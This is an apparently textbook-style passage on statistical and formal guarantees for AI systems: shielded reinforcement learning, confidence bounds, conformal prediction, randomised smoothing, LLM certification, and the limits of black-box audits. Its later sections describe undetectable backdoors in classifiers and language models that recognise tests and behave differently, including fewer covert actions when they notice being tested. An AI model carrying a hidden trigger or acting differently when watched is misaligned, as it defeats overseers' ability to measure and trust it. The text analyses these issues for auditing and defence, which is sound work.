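Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have been as safe as possible on the paths it did not take. It never blocks a safe policy, but it may allow an unsafe one. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths and is always safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. They also build shields gradually, starting from one that allows only the safest actions. After each run, the algorithm adds actions the policy attempted if even the worst policy the enlarged shield permits still meets the limit. These shields are safe and were much more permissive in the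 experiments. The algorithm has to wait until the end of a run to update the shield, because doing so after every step can allow an unsafe policy.

If the probabilities are unknown, the shield can use intervals learned from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for LTL safety formulas. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence during and after learning, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the intervals narrow. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler, memoryless rule that allows an action if the system can then stay safe for h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. The agent may still reach a state where no action meets this threshold, in which case the shield allows only actions close to the safest available.

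A shield can reduce the reward an agent earns. Suppose the robot at the junctions earns 10 for arriving, plus 2 for each shortcut, and nothing if it crashes. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 with no shortcuts, 0.81 × 12 = 9.72 with one, and 0.729 × 14 ≈ 10.21 with two. A shield that permits one shortcut reduces the expected reward by about 5 per cent, and one that blocks both reduces it by about 12 per cent. If each shortcut were worth only 1, the best policy would take neither, so neither shield would reduce the reward.

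*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested how shielding affects learning in a two-player version of Snake. Its shield looks a limited number of steps ahead and does its calculations during the game. Shielding did not reduce reward during learning, and shielded agents performed better than unshielded ones in every case. This is plausible because collisions in Snake are bad for the score as well as for safety. Other shields may slow learning. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety throughout training if the safety-relevant probabilities are known, but it enlarges the set of states and actions the agent has to learn about.

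The Snake results also suggest that an agent trained with a shield still needs the shield after training. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a blocked action may not learn to avoid that action.

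## What can be guaranteed by sampling a black box

The proofs in earlier sections need a network's weights, a model of its environment, or a set of inputs small enough to test in full. An outside tester of a commercial language model usually has none of these, but can still draw inputs at random from a chosen distribution, run the system on them and count the failures. From that count, the tester can calculate a statistical bound on the failure rate for further inputs drawn the same way.

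### Trials without a failure

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, where the 3 comes from ln 20 ≈ 3.0. A bound of 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network. If each trial is an hour of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have to drive day and night for 342 years to complete 3 billion trials.

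A 95 per cent confidence level means that, whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5 per cent of such tests will produce a bound below it. It isn't the probability that this particular system is safe; calculating that would also require a prior.

### Bounds after some failures

Most tests find some failures. The standard interval for this case comes from Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson (1934). If k of n independent trials fail, the upper bound is the p at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and the lower bound is the p at which k or more would:

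- upper bound: Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed from i = 0 to k
- lower bound: Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, summed from i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The interval contains the true rate with at least 1 − α confidence. For 12 failures in 200 trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 10 per cent.

A tester who needs only the upper bound can replace α/2 with α, which gives a bound of 3/n when there are no failures. Each failure raises the number of trials needed for the same bound.

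| Failures observed | Trials needed for a 95 per cent upper bound of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

The more familiar interval, based on the normal approximation, is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in 50 trials it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 7 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for language model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

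### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies these ideas to whole runs of a system. A simulator produces random runs, a monitor checks each run against a temporal logic formula, and a statistical test determines whether the formula holds often enough. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so this method avoids the state explosion that limits tools such as PRISM. But every simulated run has to stop, and without further knowledge of the system, a finite run cannot show whether a formula such as G F ψ (ψ holds infinitely often) is true.

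In 2002, Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed deciding such questions with Abraham Wald's sequential test, which checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to decide. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a failure rate of 1 per cent or less from one of 2 per cent or more, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. The test tracks a ratio L, the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 2 per cent divided by their probability if it is 1 per cent.

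- L starts at 1.
- Each failure multiplies L by 0.02/0.01 = 2.
- Each success multiplies L by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99.
- The test accepts the lower rate when L falls to 1/19 and the higher rate when L reaches 19 (which is 0.95/0.05).

A system that never fails passes after 291 runs, and each failure adds about 68 runs to that number. If the first five runs all fail, the test ends there. The test takes about 850 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1 per cent, and about 680 if it is 2 per cent. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 1,550. If the true rate lies between 1 and 2 per cent, the test may give either answer.

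This method is harder to apply to an MDP, because a simulator can't run one until something chooses the actions. If the simulator tosses a fair coin at s, the delivery robot from the earlier examples succeeds with probability 0.39. The maximum over all policies is 0.855 and the minimum is 0, and no number of coin-tossing runs would reveal either figure. A tool can search for a good policy and test it on fresh runs, which gives a valid lower bound on the maximum. An upper bound must also hold for the policies the search never tried. A trained network's choices are already fixed, so the problem is limited to the environment's choices, such as those of another driver.

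### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. With 99 labelled examples that played no part in training, a guarantee of 90 per cent works as follows:

1. Give each example a score for how badly the network's output fits the correct label, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave that label.
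2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

The score of the new input's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the cut-off with probability at least 90 per cent. This argument requires the 100 examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee holds for a network of any quality, but a poor network will produce large sets.

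The 90 per cent coverage is an average over inputs. If rare diseases account for 10 per cent of patients, the sets could include the right diagnosis for every common disease and miss it for every rare one. The figure is also an average over possible calibration samples. For a given sample of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points.

Tumlin and colleagues base NNV's sampling mode on conformal methods. This mode runs the network on inputs drawn from the permitted set instead of propagating the whole set through the layers, so it works for any architecture. They apply it to networks that mark regions of lung X-rays and are infeasible to analyze exactly.

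### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness for every input within a given distance, although it only samples. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the label that f gives most often.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if f gives the top label with probability p > ½ under this noise, then g gives the same label at every input within distance

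r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where distance is the ordinary Euclidean one and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof considers the worst possible f, which turns out to be one whose two labels meet at a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance d straight towards that boundary lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and this reaches ½ exactly when d = r.

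The tester doesn't know p, so they use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound instead. This limits the radius even if every noisy sample gets the same label. At 99.9 per cent confidence and σ = 0.5, a thousand samples with the same label give a radius of 1.23, and ten thousand give 1.60.

The certificate applies to g, and f may behave differently. Suppose f labels every number "safe" except those between −0.005 and 0.005, which it labels "unsafe". At 0, noise with σ = 0.5 lands in this band less than 1 per cent of the time. So g labels 0 "safe" with a certified radius of 1.2, although f labels 0 "unsafe". A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which requires many runs of f for each decision and usually loses some accuracy because of the noise.

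Sampling for such certificates can take a long time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a system still detects harmful prompts after an attacker has changed them within set limits. It uses a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of certificates takes about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each bound holds with 99 per cent confidence, but the paper does not claim that confidence for all 50 together. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct could be as low as 61 per cent.

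### Searching for rare failures

Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. A failure on input x counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is the probability of x in the original distribution and Q(x) is its probability in the new one.

Suppose the strength of a gust follows a standard normal distribution and a drone crashes if it exceeds 5. The probability of a crash is about 2.9 in 10 million. If the tester instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 5, half of them cause a crash, and 10,000 samples estimate the original probability with a standard error of about 2.4 per cent of its value. Plain sampling would need about 6 billion trials for the same precision.

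The estimate can also be badly wrong even when its reported error is small. If the drone also crashes when the gust is below −5, the true probability is twice as high, but samples centred on 5 will practically never include such a gust, so the reported error would still be about 2.4 per cent. One safeguard is to draw half the samples from the original distribution. Each failure then has a weight of at most 2, and bounds that allow for this maximum remain valid. However, if the search has missed a way to fail, these bounds need about as many samples as before.

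Adaptive search uses the results of earlier trials to choose new inputs. For example, a program testing a self-driving car might vary another car's movements to reduce the distance between the two until they collide. This can find a failure far sooner than random sampling. But 50 collisions in 1,000 adaptive trials do not mean that 5 per cent of ordinary journeys end in a collision, because the search chose those trials to cause collisions. Nor does finding no collisions show that none are possible, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause them.

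In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (words or parts of words), plain sampling found no harmful replies, so the lower bound was 0. The upper bounds ranged from 0.04 to 0.28. These bounds are wide because the budget allowed only about 11 to 95 complete replies. Nazeri and colleagues obtain positive lower bounds by also using the network's internals. They note that earlier studies, including one by Angell and colleagues that uses unsafe versions of language models for importance sampling, give estimates without guarantees.

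### Certifying language models over a distribution of prompts

An attacker can almost always find some prompt that makes a language model misbehave, so it is usually impossible to prove that the model never does. Isha Chaudhary and her co-authors instead bound how often it misbehaves on prompts from a specified distribution. The specification includes a program that draws random prompts and a judge that labels each response good or bad. The certificate is a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the rate of bad responses, computed from these labels.

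*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Each trial adds the same random prefix to all the prompts and uses a bias detector to check whether the responses differ in meaning. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training), or jailbreaks with small changes to their internal representation. The last kind works only for open models because it requires access to that representation. The paper reports no consistent relationship between a language model's size and its fairness. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) uses the same approach for questions about medicine and general knowledge, and reports weaknesses caused by ordinary noise in the prompts.

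Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend certification to conversations. They link queries of similar meaning in a graph and sample conversations as random paths through it. In one version, the next query tends to move closer to a harmful goal if the language model has just answered, and further away if it has refused. Each conversation is one trial, which fails if any reply reveals the harmful information. For the worst language model they tested, the certified lower bound on the failure rate reached 70 per cent. This rate weights each conversation by its probability under the sampling distribution, so it may differ from the share of all possible conversations that fail, unless all are equally likely.

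A high lower bound on the success rate shows that an easily sampled attack often succeeds. A low upper bound is less informative because it shows only that this attack seldom succeeds, and a real attacker may use a better one.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such specifications. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL looks at simulated road scenes and answers whether a right turn is possible. The road is always clear, so the correct answer is always yes. With 200 samples per setting, the 95 per cent interval for the share of correct answers was 78 to 88 per cent in clear weather and 3 to 10 per cent in heavy rain. Rain therefore strongly affected the answers, but in the failure the paper shows, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. Such excessive caution is less dangerous than missing an obstacle.

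These certificates also depend on the judge. If a judge misses one in five harmful replies, an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the recorded rate allows a true rate of up to 0.125 per cent. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies, a system that never causes harm appears to fail 2 per cent of the time. Certifying that a harm is very rare therefore requires a judge whose errors are at least as rare, or people to check the replies it flags.

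### A proposal for regulators

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing AI certification on sampling. It argues that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Under the proposal, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability δ and a domain ε of input variations that the system must tolerate. The developer then uses the existing tools RoMA and gRoMA to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is at most δ.

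RoMA tests a classifier around one input:

1. It draws random variations of the input within ε and runs the network on each.
2. It records the highest confidence the network gives to any incorrect label.
3. It tests whether these values follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they do not.
4. It uses the fitted normal curve to estimate how often the value would cross a failure threshold.

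gRoMA repeats this for random inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates too small to observe directly, but the accuracy of these estimates then depends on the extreme tail of the distribution. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, where a thousand samples provide almost no evidence. If one variation in a million falls into a small region where the network fails, a thousand samples will miss that region 99.9 per cent of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a region could lead to certifying an unsafe system.

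In the cited comparisons, RoMA came within 1 per cent of exact results for ACAS Xu networks and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In two tests with spelling errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, when the true values were 94.61 and 93.84. Both estimates are good, but the second is 0.1 percentage points too high, so RoMA's output is not a reliable lower bound on robustness. That error is also a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

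Their case study is an automatic emergency braking system with δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. They divide this risk between glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. They describe how certification would proceed but report no measured failure rate. The numbers would be hard to achieve:

- **Sample size.** For a Hoeffding margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure bound needs 4.6 billion trials.
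- **Units.** The limit is per hour, but the tools estimate a probability per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Converting one rate to the other requires a model of how the brakes respond to successive images.
- **Coverage.** gRoMA samples only images that the network classifies correctly before any variation. A network that misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary images could still pass.

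The first stage does not depend on these tools. Levy and Perl point out that a public threshold would separate the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement, and that outside assessors could repeat a black-box test without access to the model's weights. They suggest that the certificate could supply the evidence of robustness the AI Act requires and serve the "Measure" function in the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A regulator could avoid the normality assumption by combining such a threshold with Clopper–Pearson bounds. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000 would then require about 46,000 trials without a failure.

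### Shifts, dependence and repeated looks

Real tests often violate the assumptions behind these guarantees, with different effects on each method.

| Guarantee | Inputs change after the test | Trials depend on each other | Tester looks repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure and Clopper–Pearson bounds | May no longer hold | Bound may be too low | Needs a correction |
| Sequential test | May no longer hold | Error rates may be higher than stated | Valid for one planned test |
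| Conformal prediction | Coverage may fall | Valid if the data are exchangeable | Choosing scores or cut-offs on the same data can lower coverage |
| Randomised smoothing | Each certified radius still holds, but fewer inputs may qualify | Tester generates independent noise | Choosing σ requires fresh samples |
| Importance sampling | Can adjust for a known change | Error estimate may be too small | Needs a correction |

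The RoMA procedure shares the weaknesses of the first row and adds the assumption of normality.

Testing can still bound the failure rate when the inputs in use differ from the test inputs by a limited amount. For example, if no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 per cent. Qwen2-VL's results in the rain show how much a change in conditions can matter when the test includes only clear weather. No such bound holds if an attacker chooses the inputs, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

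Dependent trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose a tester records 3,000 camera images without a failure, 100 from each of 30 drives. If failures depend mainly on the weather or the road, each drive is effectively one trial. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of drives with a failure is then 9.5 per cent, and the tester cannot claim the bound of 0.1 per cent per image that 3,000 independent images would support. Prompts generated from a few templates raise the same problem if the tester wants to draw conclusions about other templates.

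Repeated testing increases the chance that a system passes by luck. A system with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such systems independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Dividing the permitted 5 per cent error among the 20 tests corrects for this but doubles the number of trials each system needs. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see 3,000 successes in a row from a single such system, after about 19,000 trials on average.

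Tuning a system on its test data causes the same error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies how often a language model acting as a safety filter misses an attack. It divides its data into three parts, one for generating candidate prompts for the filter, one for certifying and choosing among them, and one for the final evaluation. The bounds from the second part must account for the number of candidates, but the third part is an independent check as long as nobody uses its results to choose another prompt.

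## Properties that queries alone cannot settle

A specification such as "the output never exceeds 1" covers every permitted input, so a statistical bound on the failure rate cannot prove it. One query can disprove it, but if there are infinitely many inputs, no finite number of queries can prove it unless the tester already knows something about the system.

### The finite-query argument

Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1, and its output must never exceed 1. A tester tries the inputs 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and gets the output 0 every time. A system that always outputs 0 would give these answers, but so would this three-neuron network:

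y = 10,000 × [max(0, x − 0.5003) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5005) + max(0, x − 0.5007)]

Suppose a tester queries a safe system that always outputs 0, and no query falls between 0.5003 and 0.5007. A second, unsafe system also outputs 0 except between those two inputs, where its output rises to 2. Both systems give the tester identical answers, so any procedure that uses those answers to declare the first system safe also declares the second one safe, and is therefore unsound.

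Every finite list of queries leaves gaps where such a spike fits. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because both systems keep returning 0 and the tester therefore sends both the same queries. Random queries might hit this spike but, as with the wedge in the first section, could miss a thinner one. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) state more generally that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

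### Assuming a limit on steepness

One such assumption is that the Lipschitz constant is known. If the constant is 1, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most d. This excludes the spike, whose sides have a slope of 10,000. When the system has several inputs, the distance between two points here means the largest difference in any coordinate.

Suppose every output the tester sees is at most 0.95, which leaves a tolerance of 0.05. Each query then proves the property for all input values within 0.05 of it, so ten queries, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, prove the property for a system with one input variable. With more variables, the tester needs ten points along each dimension.

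| System | Inputs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One-number example | 1 | 10 |
| Network with as many inputs as ACAS Xu | 5 | 10⁵ |
| Greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

No other arrangement of the points would need fewer queries, because each query clears at most a tenth of the range in each dimension. Larger margins reduce the number needed. If the output at the centre of the cube is 0.5 or less, that single query proves the property in any number of dimensions. But trained networks are usually much steeper. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, a margin of 0.5 clears only the inputs within 0.005 of the queried point, and the image needs 10¹⁵⁶⁸ queries.

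The tester also needs a value for the Lipschitz constant. Queries give only a lower bound, because the function may be steeper between the queried points. A reliable upper bound is computed from the weights, for example by bounding each layer's constant and multiplying the results. A black-box tester who uses such a bound is therefore relying on someone else's white-box analysis.

### Assuming a limit on the number of states

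For a system with memory, such as a communication protocol, the tester might know an upper limit n on its number of states. Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1999 that this is enough for a proof, provided the system is deterministic and the tester can reset it. Their method, black-box checking, combines learning with model checking:

1. Build a small automaton that agrees with the system's responses so far.
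2. Check the automaton against the property. If it has a violating run, try that run on the system. Either the violation is real, or the mismatch helps to correct the automaton.
3. If the automaton has no violating run, compare it with the system on a systematic set of tests. Any difference leads back to step 1.
4. If the automaton passes tests thorough enough to expose a difference in any system with up to n states, the property holds.

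*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the number of steps in the comparison as on the order of l²·n·p^(n−l+1), where l is the number of states found so far, n is the limit on the number of states, and p is the number of possible inputs at each step. With ten possible inputs, five states found and a limit of eight, that is about 2 million steps, ignoring constant factors. If the limit is 15, it is about 38 trillion.

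A combination lock shows why the number of tests needed grows exponentially. Suppose a device behaves normally until someone enters a secret six-digit code. The code adds only six states, but the device's responses don't reveal how much of the code is right, so the tester may have to try a million codes. The method is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and each could put the system in a different state.

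### Temporal goals that sampling cannot teach

An agent that learns by trial and error is also limited to samples, which it draws from an unknown environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when such an agent can learn a good policy for an LTL formula with a guarantee fixed in advance. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

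Two small MDPs show why this is often impossible. In both, the agent starts at g, its goal is F h (eventually reach h), and it can never leave h or the trap state q.

| Action at g | First MDP | Second MDP |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | h with probability p, otherwise stay at g | q with probability p, otherwise stay at g |
| a₂ | q with probability p, otherwise stay at g | h with probability p, otherwise stay at g |

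In the first MDP, always choosing a₁ reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent can keep trying forever. Always choosing a₂ never reaches it. In the second MDP the actions swap roles. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, the two MDPs look the same and it can only guess. The chance of seeing no such transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, and a guess is then wrong at least half the time in one of the MDPs. The guarantee therefore requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

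N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on these MDPs, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

The same pair of MDPs shows that a tester may be unable to check even a given policy. The policy "always a₁" satisfies F h with probability 1 in the first MDP and 0 in the second, but a run that is still at g is consistent with both.

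Yang and colleagues prove that the guarantee is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. "Safe for 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" and "eventually reach the goal" are not. The delivery robot's task becomes finitary if the robot has to deliver the parcel within 20 steps without crashing. A deadline helps because very rare transitions are unlikely to occur before it. If p is one in a million and the agent has 100 steps, even the best policy reaches h with probability at most 0.0001, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most that much.

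The other approaches make the problem easier. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, for instance, the number of samples it needs is bounded again. Some algorithms return the best ε they can achieve in the time available, but this may be 1, which is useless. Others replace LTL with a similar language in which later events count for less.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

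A spike in a network's behaviour may be an accident of training, or someone could have planted it. A backdoor allows anyone with a secret key to change an input slightly so that the network gives the output they want. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval, and the classifier would still pass all the bank's accuracy tests.

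They prove two main results, both of which rest on cryptographic assumptions:

- **Query access.** A malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient algorithm, given query access to the original and the altered version, can find even one input on which they differ. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **Full access.** For two particular training methods, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with the weights, the architecture and the training data. One method uses random Fourier features, and the other trains ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The trainer follows the prescribed method and controls only its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems are hard for the first method, and that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is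 hard for the second.

The theorem rules out only efficient detection. An exact verifier with the weights could in principle find the small changes that flip a classifier's answer, but it might need exponential time. If a training method normally produced robust networks but also allowed an undetectable backdoor, a fast, sound verifier would have to return "unknown" for nearly all the clean networks as well as the backdoored ones. It could never prove a backdoored network robust, because such a network isn't robust. If it often proved clean networks robust, its answers would reveal which networks had backdoors, and the theorem excludes that.

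The full-access theorem covers two simple training methods and is not a result about large language models. The paper also suggests that backdoors planted through altered training data would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes a similar position in its title.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing our hands, which removes germs we cannot see. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

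Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 370 + 450, the user picks a random number, say 200, and has the program compute 370 + 200, then 450 − 200, then the sum of the two results, 570 + 250 = 820. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so the majority result over many random numbers is almost certainly right. The user never requests 370 + 450 directly, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting that input.

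The paper extends this idea to networks whose correct outputs are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and to some classifiers of yes/no data, including those whose correct labels follow a shallow decision tree. The method needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about how the network might be corrupted beyond what the user can check, such as its average accuracy. The resulting label is essentially the same whether or not the network had a backdoor, though it may not be the true label.

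This remedy assumes that the correct label is close to a low-degree polynomial of the input. As far as anyone knows, the label "pedestrian" isn't close to such a polynomial of pixel values, and the paper describes its results as preliminary. Randomised smoothing is not a substitute, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. Another remedy is for the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed training method with random numbers the user supplied. That works if the bank is only renting computing power, but it is much harder if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in choosing the method.

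### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI system, but it concerns programs that may run forever and use unlimited memory.

A fixed feed-forward network performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and stops. On a real computer it also has finitely many possible inputs, so running it on all of them would decide any property of its outputs. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has at most 2¹⁶⁰ input combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Trying them all would take more computation than any computer could perform, but verifiers can often avoid this by reasoning about whole regions of inputs. NP-complete problems are also decidable, even if, as Levy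 and Perl argue, NP-completeness makes formal verification impractical for modern networks.

The algorithm that Rice's theorem rules out has the program's full code, so this theorem is also not about black boxes. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the verified microkernel seL4. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory. Even then, limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable again, and a developer can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof.

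### Systems that recognise a test

A statistical bound from black-box tests no longer holds if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live service.

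Twelve models distinguished evaluations from real conversations with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Family | AUROC, oldest to newest model tested |
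|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The newest models in the table (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are no longer their developers' latest. Models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more realistic, and the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores on real-use transcripts. Nobody has tested the method's assumption that models answer the questions honestly.

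A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had rates of complying with requests that differed by more than 1 per cent between two settings. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. Large effects therefore seem uncommon but real. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

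Test recognition can greatly weaken a statistical bound. Suppose a system never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of the test prompts. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 provide evidence about real use. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, even if the unrecognised prompts are otherwise typical of real use. If the system recognises every prompt, the trials provide no bound. The AUROC does not supply the 90 per cent figure, because it measures how well a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, not how often it acts on that distinction unprompted. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model may behave worse in a test if it treats its actions as having no consequences.

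*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. In all six models the paper studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations. Other researchers have changed a model's behaviour by altering such internal signals. These experiments require more than black-box access.

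### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access and also "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They give several reasons:

- An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and can search for failures much more efficiently. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from white-box searches on open models.
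- Training a model further on a few examples can revive harmful abilities that safety training had hidden.
- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
- Internal evidence can count against a failure as well as for one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier can read a user's politics from the model's activations, the model is unlikely to be doing so.

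Most of these reasons concern finding failures, and only the last concerns showing that there are none. Even that evidence is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed where the auditor's failed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a milder position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box results also describe what the system does, whatever its design.

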